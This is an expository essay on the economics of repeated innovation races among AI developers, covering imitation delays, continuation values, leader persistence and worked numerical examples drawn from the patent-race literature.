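# Repeated races among AI developers: when a leader keeps its lead and how copying changes the race

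## What a repeated race is and how economists model one

A repeated race is a contest with no finish line, in which each success opens the next round. Competition among the developers of the most capable AI systems works roughly this way. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, train one generation of models after another. One of them releases a model with a new ability, the others match it some months later, and by then one of them is already working on the next advance. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek had a model of the same kind, R1 (Arbel and Tokson, *The AI Race Isn't Real*, 2026). The time between a leader's advance and a rival's working copy is the imitation delay.

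The leader is the firm with the most capable technology at a given moment, and a follower is any firm behind it. Economists have studied whether firms tend to trade these roles, and how copying affects a lead, since the 1970s, mostly in the context of patents. The models relevant to AI use the same few tools.

### The basic tools

Nobody knows in advance when research will succeed, so economists give each firm an arrival rate, which is the chance per unit of time that its research produces its next success. A lab with an arrival rate of 0.1 a month has roughly a one-in-ten chance of a breakthrough in any given month and waits ten months on average. Labs' rates add up, so if a rival has a rate of 0.2 a month, the first breakthrough by either lab comes at a rate of 0.3 a month, or after a little more than three months on average. The slower lab has a one-in-three chance of making that breakthrough.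 In the simplest models, the rate depends only on current effort, so a lab that has searched for two years without a breakthrough is no closer to one than a lab that has just started. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, calls this property memorylessness.

Discounting converts future money into its value today. At a discount rate of 1 percent a month, a dollar due in a year is worth about 89 cents now, and a profit of $10 million a month forever is worth $1 billion.

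Few leaders can expect to keep their profit forever. Suppose the $10 million a month lasts only until a rival overtakes, and the rival's arrival rate is 0.1 a month. The risk of losing the profit works like extra discounting, so the firm divides $10 million by 0.11 instead of 0.01, and its position is worth about $91 million. This calculation assumes that an overtaken firm is worth nothing. If the firm instead stays in the race as a follower, and a follower's position is worth $40 million, the leader's position is worth about $127 million. That figure is a continuation value, which is the value of a firm's position counting all future rounds, discounted to the present. Doraszelski reads such values as asset prices. The leader collects $10 million a month but has a one-in-ten monthly risk of losing $87 million, which leaves an expected gain of about $1.3 million a month, a fair 1 percent return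 on $127 million. The example assumes the $40 million, but in a full model the follower's value depends on its chance of retaking the lead, and therefore on what the lead is worth.

The state of the race is the short list of present facts that affect future profits. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) uses two numbers, the research experience that each of two firms has built up. *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead* (Hörner, 2004) uses only one, the difference between the numbers of innovations the two firms have introduced, so a race at seven innovations to six is in the same state as one at three to two.

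A Markov perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that depend only on the current state and from which no firm can gain by deviating in any state. Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium*, summarise the idea as "bygones are bygones". Suppose two labs tacitly agree to go slowly, and each will speed up for good if the other ever does. A Markov strategy cannot punish a past burst of speed that has left no mark on the state, so the analysis excludes agreements that depend on such punishment. Economists accept this restriction because it leaves far fewer possible equilibria and shows clearly how being ahead or behind affects behaviour. But when firms in such a model race faster than they would like, part of the reason may be that the modeller ruled out the tacit agreements that could have slowed them.

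### Gap, lag and catch-up time

"Six months ahead" can mean several things, and results about who keeps a lead depend on which one is meant. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), which models two rival AI powers, distinguishes three measures. The capability gap is the difference between the leader's and the follower's technology on some scale. The calendar lag is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's level if the leader stopped advancing.

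For example, a leader might have 100 points and a follower 88, with both gaining 2 points a month. The gap is 12 points. The leader had 88 points six months ago, so the lag is six months. If the follower relies only on its own research and keeps gaining 2 points a month, it will reach the leader's current level in six months, so the catch-up time is also six months.

The follower might instead depend on copying, meaning progress it makes by using what the leader has already found. In this example, its own research adds only half a point a month, and copying closes an eighth of the remaining gap each month. At a gap of 12 points, copying adds 1.5 points a month, for a total of 2, so the gap and lag are the same as before. But once the leader stops, the follower has less to copy each month. It is still about 3.6 points behind after six months and draws level only after about eleven. Gan gives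 the general formula: if own research adds *a* points a month and copying closes a share *δ* of the remaining gap each month, the time to catch up from a gap of *G* points is ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)/*δ*. Here that is 8 × ln 4, or 11.1 months.

Gan's main scenario has a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, and copying accounts for 81 percent of the follower's progress at first. The two times come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than from measurements, and the 81 percent is the share that makes the model fit those times.

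When progress speeds up, the gap can also grow while the lag stays the same. In the same scenario, the leader takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the capability scale and about 3 months to cover the rest. A six-month lag equals about 6 percent of the scale at the start and more than half of it when the leader reaches the top.

Outsiders mostly see released models. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI firms whose internal capabilities become observable, and start to earn profits, only after a deployment lag. If one developer holds its models back for longer than another, the gap between their released models differs from the gap between their internal ones.

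### Races for a single prize

Early models covered a single race for one prize. In Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), identical firms compete for one invention, and the first to succeed takes the whole reward. Each firm pays for its research once, at the start, and a larger payment buys a higher arrival rate for the invention. If *h* is a firm's arrival rate, *a* is the sum of its rivals' rates and *r* is the discount rate, the firm's chance of winning is *h*/(*a* + *h*). A prize worth *V* on the day of success is worth *Vh*/(*a* + *h* + *r*) to the firm at the start, before subtracting its outlay. Loury found that when more firms compete, each spends less, but the invention still arrives sooner because more firms are trying. He also found that each firm spends more than is best for society, because it ignores how its extra research lowers its rivals' chances of winning.

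Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation* (a reply to Loury under the same main title), had firms pay for research month by month until one of them wins. With that change, each firm works harder when it has more rivals, whereas in Loury's model it eases off. The reason is continuation value: a firm that wins gains the prize but gives up its place in the race, and that place is worth less when there are more rivals. If the prize is 100, and a place is worth 30 against one rival and 15 against four, then winning is a gain of 70 in the small race and 85 in the crowded one. So whether competition makes a firm try harder can depend on when the firm pays for its research.

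Reinganum, another economist who studied research rivalry, classed both models as static because each firm picks a single level of investment and keeps to it. Fudenberg and colleagues argued that such a contest is not a race at all, because past research has no effect on a firm's present chances and so no firm can pull ahead.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) applies the single-prize model to AI. Several teams compete to build the first true AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster worth zero to everyone. A team values its own success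 at 1 and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity", a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much it minds losing.

In one version of the model, no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and the maximum capability is 1. Two teams at full enmity each choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams at full enmity, it is 80 percent. If the enmity between two teams falls to one half, both take full precautions. Armstrong and colleagues found it surprising that when two fully hostile teams each learn their own capability, the chance of disaster rises from 50 percent to about 67 percent. It rises because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take fewer precautions.

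This account helps explain why a race can erode safety, but it poorly describes a contest over successive generations of AI models, because it ends when one firm wins the prize. In a repeated race, a firm that loses one generation can win the next and a winner has to defend its position, so losing is less harmful and winning less valuable than in the model. The model also leaves out the kind of copying that matters in AI, which puts the loser back in contention. Doraszelski does allow the loser a smaller payoff from imitating the discovery, but only at the end of the game. Finally, firms in these models earn nothing until one of them wins, whereas AI developers sell each generation while they build the next. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) correct this last problem in *Racing to Ruin*, a model of two firms whose research may set off a disaster. Each firm earns profits continuously, and they rise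 with its own technology and fall with its rival's.

Recent work on AI races still includes a large final prize. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players choose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds, after which each round has a 20 percent chance of being the last. The prize in each round is 4, and the prize for winning the race is 100. A game lasts nine rounds on average, so the round prizes total about 36, well below the final prize.

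### Whether "race" is the right word

The law professors Arbel and Tokson think the race metaphor is a mistake. They are writing about the United States and China, but most of their argument also applies to companies. They see no finish line in AI comparable to the Moon landing, which settled the space race. They think copying weakens the metaphor further. OpenAI disclosed little about how o1 worked, but competitors learned from its release that the approach was effective and shifted their efforts toward it. On this view, a leader that speeds up may also speed up its followers. Arbel and Tokson also see little to keep customers from leaving, since AI products have few network effects (the advantage a service gains from already having many users) and people may switch between models based on cost and convenience. They grant that a lead in AI is worth having, but only as much as a lead in any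 other globally competitive industry.

Without a finish line, the one-prize model does not apply, but there can still be a repeated race, which requires only that being ahead brings a higher payoff than being behind. In Hörner's model, two firms innovate forever and still spend money to get ahead or stay there. In *Why Open Source?*, Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026) build this condition into their model of AI competition, where a developer's payoff is its own progress minus that of its best competitor. They trace the idea of AI as a perpetual research race to a 2019 paper by Askell and colleagues.

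Arbel and Tokson's argument is stronger on the size of the reward. In the earlier example, the leader earns $10 million a month and would be worth $40 million as a follower. When a rival's arrival rate was 0.1 a month, the lead was worth $87 million more than the follower's place. At a rate of 1 a month, a lead lasts one month on average, and the difference shrinks to less than $10 million. This calculation holds the follower's $40 million fixed, which a full model would not. Fast copying can therefore remove most of the incentive to race hard without ending the race. It also weakens the political claim that a country must win at any cost, because a lead with a limited value justifies only limited costs.

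Arbel and Tokson's claim that AI has no endpoint is less secure. An AI system that could improve itself might turn a small lead into a permanent one, and the contest would then again resemble a race for a single prize. Arbel and Tokson doubt this will happen, arguing that returns to research usually diminish and that hardware and electricity will be the bottlenecks. Gan, by contrast, ends the contest when one side's AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the contest can end in a catastrophe that wipes out every firm's profits. The chance of this catastrophe per unit of time, called the disaster hazard, gives firms a reason to care how fast they go even when the contest has no finish line.

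## What winning is worth when the race starts again

In a repeated race, the winner of a round gets some profit and a position in the next round. The value of that position depends on how hard the firms will compete from then on, so working out what the present round is worth requires working out the later ones too. Doraszelski treats "models of repeated races" as a separate class, concerned with different questions from models of a single race.

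The calculation becomes manageable if the race keeps returning to the same positions. Suppose two labs are level, one makes a breakthrough, and the other copies it, so they are level again. If profits, costs and chances are the same as before, the labs have no reason to behave differently, so being level is worth as much in round fifty as in round one. We can call this a renewal equilibrium, in which each success returns the race to one of a few fixed positions and the labs play from there as before. Economists usually use the term "stationary Markov perfect equilibrium", where "stationary" means that strategies do not depend on the date.

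The method works only if the rounds resemble one another. If each generation of AI models cost ten times as much to develop as the last but earned only twice as much, the value of being level would change from round to round. The method still works when costs and profits grow, as long as they grow in step.

### A worked example

Two labs start level. Each chooses an arrival rate of *n* breakthroughs a year, which costs it *n*²/2 million dollars a year. A rate of 2 costs $2 million a year and a rate of 4 costs $8 million. The first lab to succeed earns a profit of *π* a year for *D* years, until its rival has a working copy. Competition then eliminates the profit, and the race restarts with the labs level again. To keep the algebra short, we assume that neither lab works on the next breakthrough while the lead lasts.

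Let *r* be the discount rate and let *d* = e^(−*rD*), which is today's value of a dollar due when the copy is ready. At the moment of the breakthrough, the profit from one lead is worth

*W* = *π*(1 − *d*)/*r*.

If *π* is $10 million a year, *r* is 10 percent a year and the delay is six months, then *d* is about 0.951 and *W* is about $4.88 million. If the same profit lasted forever, it would be worth $100 million.

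Now let *V* be the value of being level. A lab that wins gets *W* and is level again after the delay, so its position is worth *W* + *dV*. A lab that loses gets no profit but is also level again after the delay, so its position is worth *dV*. While the labs are level, each has a chance *n* per year of moving from *V* to *W* + *dV*. One more unit of *n* therefore brings an expected gain of *W* + *dV* − *V* a year, and it costs *n* a year, because that is the slope of *n*²/2. A lab raises its effort until the two are equal:

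*n* = *W* − (1 − *d*)*V*.

*V* must also earn a fair return of *rV* a year. The lab's own research brings in *n* × *n* a year, since *n* is both the chance of success and the gain from it, and costs *n*²/2. Meanwhile the rival, working equally hard, succeeds at rate *n*, and each time it does the lab drops from *V* to *dV*. Putting these together gives

*rV* = *n*²/2 − *n*(1 − *d*)*V*.

Eliminating *V* gives a quadratic equation, (3/2)*n*² + (*r*/(1 − *d*) − *W*)*n* − *π* = 0, whose positive root is the equilibrium effort. The results for three copying delays follow, with money in millions of dollars.

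| Copying delay | Profit from one lead, *W* | Cost of postponing the next race, (1 − *d*)*V* | Effort, *n* | Value of being level, *V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.47 | 0.36 | 2.11 | 14.6 |
| 6 months | 4.88 | 1.19 | 3.69 | 24.3 |
| 12 months | 9.52 | 2.87 | 6.65 | 30.2 |

The term (1 − *d*)*V* is the value a lab loses by waiting for the next race. A lab that is level already has a valuable chance of winning the current race. Any breakthrough ends that race and delays the next one by *D* years. The delay hurts the winner as well as the loser, so a win is worth less to a lab than the profit it brings. The term grows quickly with the delay, which is why doubling the delay from six months to twelve nearly doubles *W* but raises effort by only 80 percent.

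In the equation for *rV*, *n*²/2 is a lab's net return from its research, and *n*(1 − *d*)*V* is the loss it expects its rival to cause. The rival causes this loss only by making the lab wait for another chance, and takes nothing the lab already has.

When copying always restores equality, the winner's position is worth *W* + *dV* and the loser's is worth *dV*, so winning rather than losing is worth exactly *W*, the profit from one lead. Later rounds cancel out because both labs will enter them on equal terms. At least under these assumptions, a lab that treats each round as if it decided the whole future is overestimating the stakes.

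If copying never happens, the example becomes a single race for a prize of $100 million, and effort is about 66.7, roughly eighteen times its level with a six-month copying delay. If copying is almost immediate, effort falls almost to zero, because a lab pays for its research and gets no lead in return. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds a milder slowdown when AI labs publish every capability finding immediately. They all slow to the pace they would choose together, because none can get ahead.

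In this example, labs can work harder and still make slower progress. With a three-month delay, breakthroughs come slightly less than six months apart on average, counting both the race and the lead that follows. With a twelve-month delay, the labs work three times as hard while they are level, but breakthroughs come about thirteen months apart. Progress is slower because research stops during each lead, which is the least realistic part of the example.

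Parra (2019), in *Sequential innovation, patent policy, and the dynamics of the replacement effect*, drops that assumption in an otherwise similar model. A leader earns a fixed profit until its patent expires, when rivals imitate the technology and all firms compete on equal terms. Research has the same quadratic cost, and every innovation starts a new patent term. But the leader and followers can keep investing throughout, so a follower may overtake the leader before the patent expires. Immediately after an innovation, the leader does no research, since another success would only replace a new patent with an identical one. Its investment rises as expiry approaches because it has less remaining patent profit to replace.

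Effort in Parra's model therefore changes within each round but follows the same pattern in every round. Parra notes that earlier work on endless sequences of innovations avoided this complication, for example by assuming that patents last forever or end at random. Changes in effort probably matter for AI too, because a leader that expects rivals to catch up soon has more reason to hurry than one that has just pulled ahead. But the model fits AI imperfectly, because a patent has a known expiry date and makes the invention public, whereas an AI lab can only guess when a rival will have a working copy and may disclose very little.

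### Luck and persistence

In the worked example, the last winner has no advantage in the next race, but it can still win several times in a row. Suppose the winner of each round has the same chance *q* of winning the next. A run then has one certain win, a second with probability *q*, a third with probability *q*², and so on. These probabilities add up to an expected run of 1/(1 − *q*) wins, which is two if *q* is 0.5 and five if *q* is 0.8.

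Long runs are not rare even when luck alone decides. When *q* is 0.5, about 6 percent of runs last at least five wins, and when *q* is 0.8, about 41 percent do. Five straight wins by one lab are some evidence that it has an advantage, but not much if an observer picked out the lab because of its streak.

Counting every round is safer. Ten rounds between two labs contain nine occasions on which the previous winner could repeat. Seven repeats would look like an entrenched leader, but seven or more would occur about 9 percent of the time even if each round were a coin toss. If *q*, the previous winner's chance of repeating, were 0.8, they would occur about 74 percent of the time. Seven repeats therefore suggest that the previous winner has an advantage but don't establish it, and few industries offer many more than ten rounds under constant conditions.

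A real advantage also raises the stakes. Suppose each win brings a profit of *W*, a dollar at the next round is worth *β* today, and research costs the two labs the same. Let *Δ* be the difference between the value of having just won and the value of having just lost. The last winner takes the next round with probability *q* and the last loser takes it with probability 1 − *q*, so the winner is ahead by 2*q* − 1 in its chance of gaining the same difference again. This gives *Δ* = *W* + *β*(2*q* − 1)*Δ*, or

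*Δ* = *W*/(1 − *β*(2*q* − 1)).

Winning is worth more than its immediate profit, *W*, when *q* is above 0.5, and less when *q* is below it. At *q* = 0.5, *Δ* equals *W*, as in the worked example. With *β* at 0.95, a *q* of 0.8 makes winning worth about 2.3 times *W*, because winning this round improves the odds of winning the next. If *q* is 0.3, so that winners tend to lose the next round, winning is worth about 0.72 times *W*.

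This formula takes *q* as given. In most models, *q* results from the firms' choices of effort, and the size of *Δ* affects those choices. *q* depends largely on what a winner carries into the next round.

### When only the profits carry over

At minimum, the winner of a race earns a temporary income. In *Innovation and Industry Evolution*, Reinganum (1985) studied a market with one incumbent, several challengers and a sequence of innovations. The incumbent holds the current patent but is otherwise identical to its challengers. It earns monopoly profits until someone develops a better innovation, and then the race begins again with a new incumbent. Reinganum found that the incumbent is "soon overthrown by a more inventive challenger", and presented this as a formal version of what the economist Joseph Schumpeter called creative destruction.

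This turnover has two causes. The first is the number of challengers. If an incumbent faces four challengers and all five firms work equally hard, *q* is 0.2 and the expected run is 1.25 wins. The second is that the incumbent has less to gain, because a new success partly replaces profits it already earns (the replacement effect). If it works half as hard as each of the four challengers, the expected run falls only to about 1.13 wins. Against a single challenger, the same difference in effort cuts the run more, from 2 wins to 1.5. So a leader with many challengers would soon lose its place even if it tried as hard as they did, while in a two-firm race how long it leads depends a good deal on its incentives.

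*A Model of Growth Through Creative Destruction* (Aghion and Howitt, 1992) bases a theory of economic growth on the same kind of sequence. Each innovation raises productivity by a fixed factor and gives its inventor a monopoly until the next one. Everyone can build on the latest technology, so all researchers start each round from the same point. Outsiders would gain more than the monopolist from the next innovation, so the monopolist does no research and an outsider always replaces it. In the run-length formula, this means *q* is zero and every run is a single win.

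The main result is that the prospect of the next innovation lowers the value of the current one, and therefore the incentive to look for it. The risk of replacement again works like extra discounting, so if the next innovation arrives at rate *a*, the monopoly is worth *π*/(*r* + *a*). With the profit and discount rate of the worked example and an average of one innovation a year, that is $9.1 million instead of $100 million.

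This limits how much higher profits can help a winner. Take a simplified version in which profits are constant, anyone may start a research project, and raising the arrival rate by one innovation a year costs $5 million a year. New projects will start until a win is worth exactly $5 million, which happens when innovations arrive 1.9 times a year. If the monopoly profit then doubles from $10 million to $20 million a year, the arrival rate rises to 3.9 and a win is still worth $5 million, because the winner earns more each year but is replaced sooner.

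In Aghion and Howitt's full model, future research also bids up the wages of the skilled workers whom the monopolist employs. If people expect a lot of research in the next round, winning the current one is worth little, so they do little research now. Research can therefore alternate between high and low from one innovation to the next. In an extreme case, people expect so much research in the next round that they do none in the current one, so the next round never comes and growth ends.

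In Aghion and Howitt's model, a lead ends when someone invents something better, while in the worked example it ends when someone copies the leader. AI developers face both threats, and the effects do not simply add up. A lead that earns $10 million a year is worth $4.88 million if only copying can end it, after six months, and $9.1 million if only a new breakthrough can end it, at a rate of one a year. If whichever comes first ends it, the lead is worth about $3.8 million. Adding the threat of replacement therefore reduces the lead's value by about $1 million, compared with more than $90 million if the leader could otherwise have kept its monopoly forever. The reduction is smaller because quick copying already removes most of the profit that a better product would take away.

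Real leaders are probably less passive than these models imply. Etro's *Innovation by Leaders* (2004) starts from the observation that incumbent monopolists do a great deal of research and often stay ahead through several innovations. Etro changed one assumption in the standard model by letting the leader commit to a level of research, for instance by building laboratories, before its challengers choose theirs. If new challengers can also enter freely, more of them enter when the leader does less research. The leader's own research then has no effect on how soon its present monopoly ends, so it no longer has a reason to hold back, and it invests more than any challenger. If the number of challengers is fixed, the early commitment leads the leader to do even less research than it would otherwise.

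Such reversals are common in this literature. In *Patent Races with a Sequence of Innovations*, the working-paper version of her 1985 article, Reinganum complained that replacing one assumption with an equally plausible one kept overturning results. That is a reason for caution about the prediction that leaders soon fall. The prediction also assumes that the winner keeps nothing except a patent. A leading AI developer may keep experienced staff, computing capacity and unreleased models, which could help it in the next round.

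### When winning changes the next round

A win can also affect whether a firm gets to compete again. *Recurrent Preemption Games* (Matsushima, 2020) models a sequence of contests over when to adopt a new technology. In each contest, two companies have a fixed period to develop the technology. Its value rises steadily the longer a company waits, but only the first company to adopt it gets anything. A company does not know whether its rival is present, and it wins automatically if the rival is absent. Only one of two rivals goes on to the next contest, where it may meet a new opponent.

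The contest over timing restarts each time with no technological lead, and only admission to the next race carries over. Winning one race might make a developer more likely to enter the next one, because it has built up better skills and information, or less likely, because its present technology ties it down (the innovator's dilemma). Matsushima also suggests that the loser could hire away people the winner has trained.

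Matsushima found that the game has only one symmetric equilibrium, in which companies choose their adoption times at random within a range. Let *u* be the chance that no rival is present and *w* the winner's chance of going on when there is a rival. No company adopts before a fraction *u*(1 − *w*)/*w* of the development period has passed. If *u* is 0.2 and the winner and loser are equally likely to go on, the earliest adoption comes 20 percent of the way through the period, as in a single contest with no future. With the same *u*, the earliest adoption comes at 5 percent if the winner's chance of going on is 80 percent, and at about 47 percent if it is 30 percent.

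The threshold is again a one-half chance that the winner goes on to another round. Above it, companies rush and adopt less developed technology, because being first also improves their chance of another round. Below it, the prospect of another round gives them a reason to hold back. Companies do not benefit from the larger stakes, because everyone competes harder for the same places. With *u* at 0.2, raising the winner's chance of going on from 50 to 80 percent lowers the value of being in the game by more than a third.

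In an extension of the model, the quality of the technology varies from round to round. If winning helps a company reach the next round, companies rush most over the poorest technologies and adopt the worst immediately. Developing a poor technology is worth little, so they are competing mostly for a place in the next round. If winning hurts a company's chances of reaching the next round, companies compete hardest over the best technologies.

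Even a large advantage in getting into the next round extends a leader's run only modestly. A winner with an 80 percent chance of going on still has to beat its next opponent. If rivals are present in both rounds and the companies are evenly matched, it wins again only 40 percent of the time, for an expected run of about 1.7 wins. Losing also does more damage in the model than it generally has in the AI industry, where a lab that comes second with one AI system can usually try again with the next. The model fits best where a developer that does badly in one round loses the funding, computing power or staff it needs to continue.

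The winner may instead keep a limited advantage over the same rival. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026) model this as an "iterated incumbency contest" in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*. A coin toss picks the first incumbent. Each later round may bring an outside shock, such as a change in technology or customer demand. If there is no shock, the incumbent keeps its place without a fight. After a shock, the two firms compete again on terms that favour the incumbent. For example, the incumbent might need to win only one battle, while the challenger must win several before the incumbent wins any. Whoever is the incumbent after the last round collects a prize.

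After a shock, firms compete again for the leading position. The incumbent keeps a head start, which is the same size however many rounds it has won. Deng and colleagues proved that as the number of rounds grows, the incumbent becomes almost certain to lose its place at some point. They contrast this with a tug-of-war, in which every win adds to the lead. In that case, the firm behind eventually gives up, even with many battles left, and the leader's chance of winning overall approaches certainty.

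A leader that is almost certain to lose its place at some point may still keep it for a very long time. Suppose a shock comes in one round out of five, and the challenger must then win three even battles in a row, which it does one time in eight. The leader then loses its place in 2.5 percent of rounds. Its chance of surviving 200 rounds is under 1 percent, but its expected run is 40 rounds, or four decades if a round lasts a year. The theorem establishes that the lead is insecure in the long run, but a firm or a government may care more about how long the lead lasts.

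Deng and colleagues also found that if the incumbent's advantage is large enough and the contest is long enough, the two firms together spend almost the full value of the prize. The incumbent could lose a great deal from a single defeat, and the challenger has a reason to keep competing because one success would give it the same advantage. They suggest that shocks of this kind explain the decline of Nokia in mobile phones and Kodak in photography, but they do not test the model against either case.

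The result about spending depends heavily on the final prize. A firm that leads for 39 rounds and loses the last one gets nothing, whereas in the worked example all of a lab's income comes from temporary leads. AI developers also earn money before the end, so they have less reason to spend everything on finishing first. The contrast with the tug-of-war does not depend on the prize in the same way. If outside changes regularly cut a leader's accumulated advantage back to a fixed head start, a follower that is far behind can still have a reason to compete.

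## Whether the leader or the follower works harder

A leader that works harder than its follower tends to widen the gap between them, a pattern economists call increasing dominance. If the follower works harder, the gap tends to close and the two may repeatedly swap the lead. The last winner's chance of winning again, *q* in the formulas above, depends heavily on which of them works harder.

Economists have built reasonable models in which the leader works harder, and others in which the follower does. Rasmusen (1989), in *A Theory of Rivalry*, called this the "Avis Question", after the car-rental company that advertised itself as a number two that tried harder. Rasmusen warned that "merely to answer the Avis Question for a particular model is useless", because so many influences are at work. Knowing which assumption produces which answer is more useful.

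### The replacement and efficiency effects

Suppose a leader earns $10 million a month from its AI model and a follower earns nothing. Both can try to make the next advance, but only the first to succeed can sell it. The old model is still worth selling after a modest advance, but not after a drastic one.

| Profit, $ million a month | Modest advance | Drastic advance |
|---|---|---|
| Leader, before the advance | 10 | 10 |
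| Leader, if it makes the advance | 12 | 20 |
| Leader, if the follower makes it | 4 | 0 |
| Follower, if it makes the advance | 5 | 20 |
| Leader's gain compared with no advance | 2 | 10 |
| Leader's gain compared with losing | 8 | 20 |
| Follower's gain | 5 | 20 |

The leader already earns $10 million, so a modest advance adds only $2 million to its profit, while the same advance would bring the follower $5 million. This is the replacement effect. Etro calls it the Arrow effect, after the economist Kenneth Arrow, who described it in 1962. By this comparison, the follower has the stronger incentive in both columns.

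But the comparison assumes that nothing changes if the leader fails. If the follower makes the modest advance instead, the leader's profit falls to $4 million. If the leader succeeds, it has both products and earns $12 million, so success is worth $8 million to the leader but only $5 million to the follower. The leader has more to gain because two competing firms would earn only $9 million between them, less than one firm with both products. This efficiency effect is central to a 1982 model by the economists Gilbert and Newbery. In Rasmusen's summary, a monopolist outspends its rival if a monopoly with both technologies would earn more than the two firms would as competitors. It may do so even if it has no plans to use the new technology. With a drastic advance, the effect gives the leader no edge, since whoever succeeds earns the same $20 million.

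Which of the two effects is larger depends on *p*, the chance that the follower makes the advance if the leader doesn't. In the modest case, the leader's gain from succeeding is 12 − 4*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 2 + 6*p*, so the leader gains more than the follower when *p* is above one half. In the drastic case, the leader's gain is 10 + 10*p*, which is less than the follower's 20 unless *p* is 1.

Much of the disagreement between the early models comes from their assumptions about whether innovation will be delayed if the incumbent does less research. In Gilbert and Newbery's model, research has a predictable result, so the rival is certain to get the technology if the monopolist does not. In Reinganum's 1983 model, nobody knows when research will succeed, and the incumbent invests less than each challenger. Rasmusen notes that in Reinganum's later model of repeated innovation, the firms' efforts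 determine when the next success comes, so the incumbent has little reason to hurry it. A leading AI developer with several close rivals has little reason to expect that doing less research would delay the next advance, which weakens the replacement effect.

### How a tiny head start can end a race

In the profit table, each advance is a separate prize. When research builds up over time, being ahead can matter much more, and in an extreme case a tiny lead ends the contest immediately. Fudenberg and colleagues call this ε-preemption, where ε is an arbitrarily small head start.

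In the basic example, two firms want the same patent. Each pays a fixed cost per month, and its chance of making the discovery in a given month rises with the total time it has spent on research. A firm alone would expect a profit, but if both firms stayed in until the discovery, both would expect a loss. A firm that stops cannot come back. Both work at the same fixed pace, so the firm that started first always has the higher chance each month, though the other could still make the discovery first.

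Suppose the leader started one month earlier. After 24 months, it can expect to break even from then on, even if the follower never quits. The follower has only 23 months of experience and faces a stronger rival, so it would still expect a loss. The leader will now stay whatever happens, and the follower has to quit.

Both firms can work this out in advance. A month earlier, the leader would accept a small further loss because it knows the follower is about to quit. The follower gains nothing by waiting, so it should quit then. The same reasoning applies to the month before that, and so on back to the start. The follower therefore drops out immediately, even though its chance of making the discovery first would have been almost as good as the leader's.

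The follower quits because it can never become the favourite. If it could jump ahead of the leader, for instance by using a riskier method, it might stay. Fudenberg and colleagues show that this can happen when research has stages, because the follower might make a preliminary invention first and enter the second stage alone. Suppose the patent is worth $100 million, second-stage research costs $20 million a year and succeeds at a rate of 0.5 a year, and the discount rate is 10 percent. By their formulas, reaching the second stage is worth $50 million to a firm that is there alone, and about $27 million to each firm if both are there. The chance of getting there alone can keep a follower in the race, though for some costs and success rates it still quits at the start.

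Competition can also continue if firms see each other's research only after a delay, because a follower can speed up and catch the leader before the leader responds. In this version, firms that are nearly level compete hard, and a firm that falls far enough behind drops out. As the delay shrinks to zero, the outcome returns to ε-preemption. Secrecy may therefore help keep a race going by delaying the leader's response.

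*Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) finds a similarly one-sided outcome in a related model. The winner of a race to a finish line often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and competition affects it only in the first stage, if at all.

An AI follower would probably give up more slowly than these results imply. ε-preemption requires that two firms cannot both make money by staying in the race. If the market can support several developers, a follower can earn a profit without becoming the favourite. A follower in a repeated race can also hope to do better in the next round.

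### Uncertain progress and joint payoffs

Followers are less likely to give up when luck affects each step. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, modelled such a race and found that the leader works harder than the follower. Both work harder as the gap narrows. The follower stays in the race but tends to fall further behind.

Doraszelski attributes this pattern to what the economists Grossman and Shapiro called the pure progress effect. A firm closer to the finish has more to gain from its next success. In the patent example above, the position of a firm alone in the second stage is worth $50 million, and the firm gains another $50 million by making the discovery. If a first-stage firm's position is worth $20 million, it gains only $30 million by reaching the second stage alone.

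This explanation requires a finishing line, but Rasmusen found another that does not. In Rasmusen's model, two firms share a fixed total profit each period, and a firm can be ahead, level or behind. Both firms work hardest, and so spend the most, when they are level, because each can then either take the lead or lose ground.

Suppose that in the last period a firm earns 30 if it is ahead, 20 if level and 10 if behind. Each firm spends 3 on research if they are level and 1 if they are not. If we ignore any change of position during that period, a firm nets 29 if ahead, 17 if level and 9 if behind. In the period before, the leader therefore stands to lose 12 if the follower draws level, while the follower stands to gain only 8. Earnings before research spending are evenly spaced, so the difference arises because firms spend more on research when they are level.

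The result is fragile. Rasmusen abandoned the paper in draft and noted a flaw in its proof for races of more than two periods. The leader's extra incentive also disappears if a follower always jumps straight from behind to ahead, because the follower then skips the expensive position of being level with the leader.

In *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993) studied profits and research costs together and found that the race tends to move in the direction where the firms' joint payoffs are greater. Suppose both firms have the same research costs, and one more step of lead would raise the value of the leader's position by 10 and lower the follower's by 6. The leader works harder because it has more to gain than the follower has to lose, so the race tends to move toward the wider gap, where the firms' joint value is higher by 4.

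Either the leader or the follower may have more reason to work hard, depending on whether drawing level would lower or raise their joint profit. Suppose the leader earns 12 and the follower 2. If drawing level would leave each firm with 5, their joint profit would fall from 14 to 10. The leader would lose 7 and the follower would gain 3, so the leader has more reason to work. If the firms served different customers, drawing level might leave each with 8, raising their joint profit to 16. The follower would then gain 6 and the leader would lose 4, so the follower would have more reason to work. Arbel and Tokson suggest that AI customers may switch easily, which points to the first case, at least for developers that sell close substitutes.

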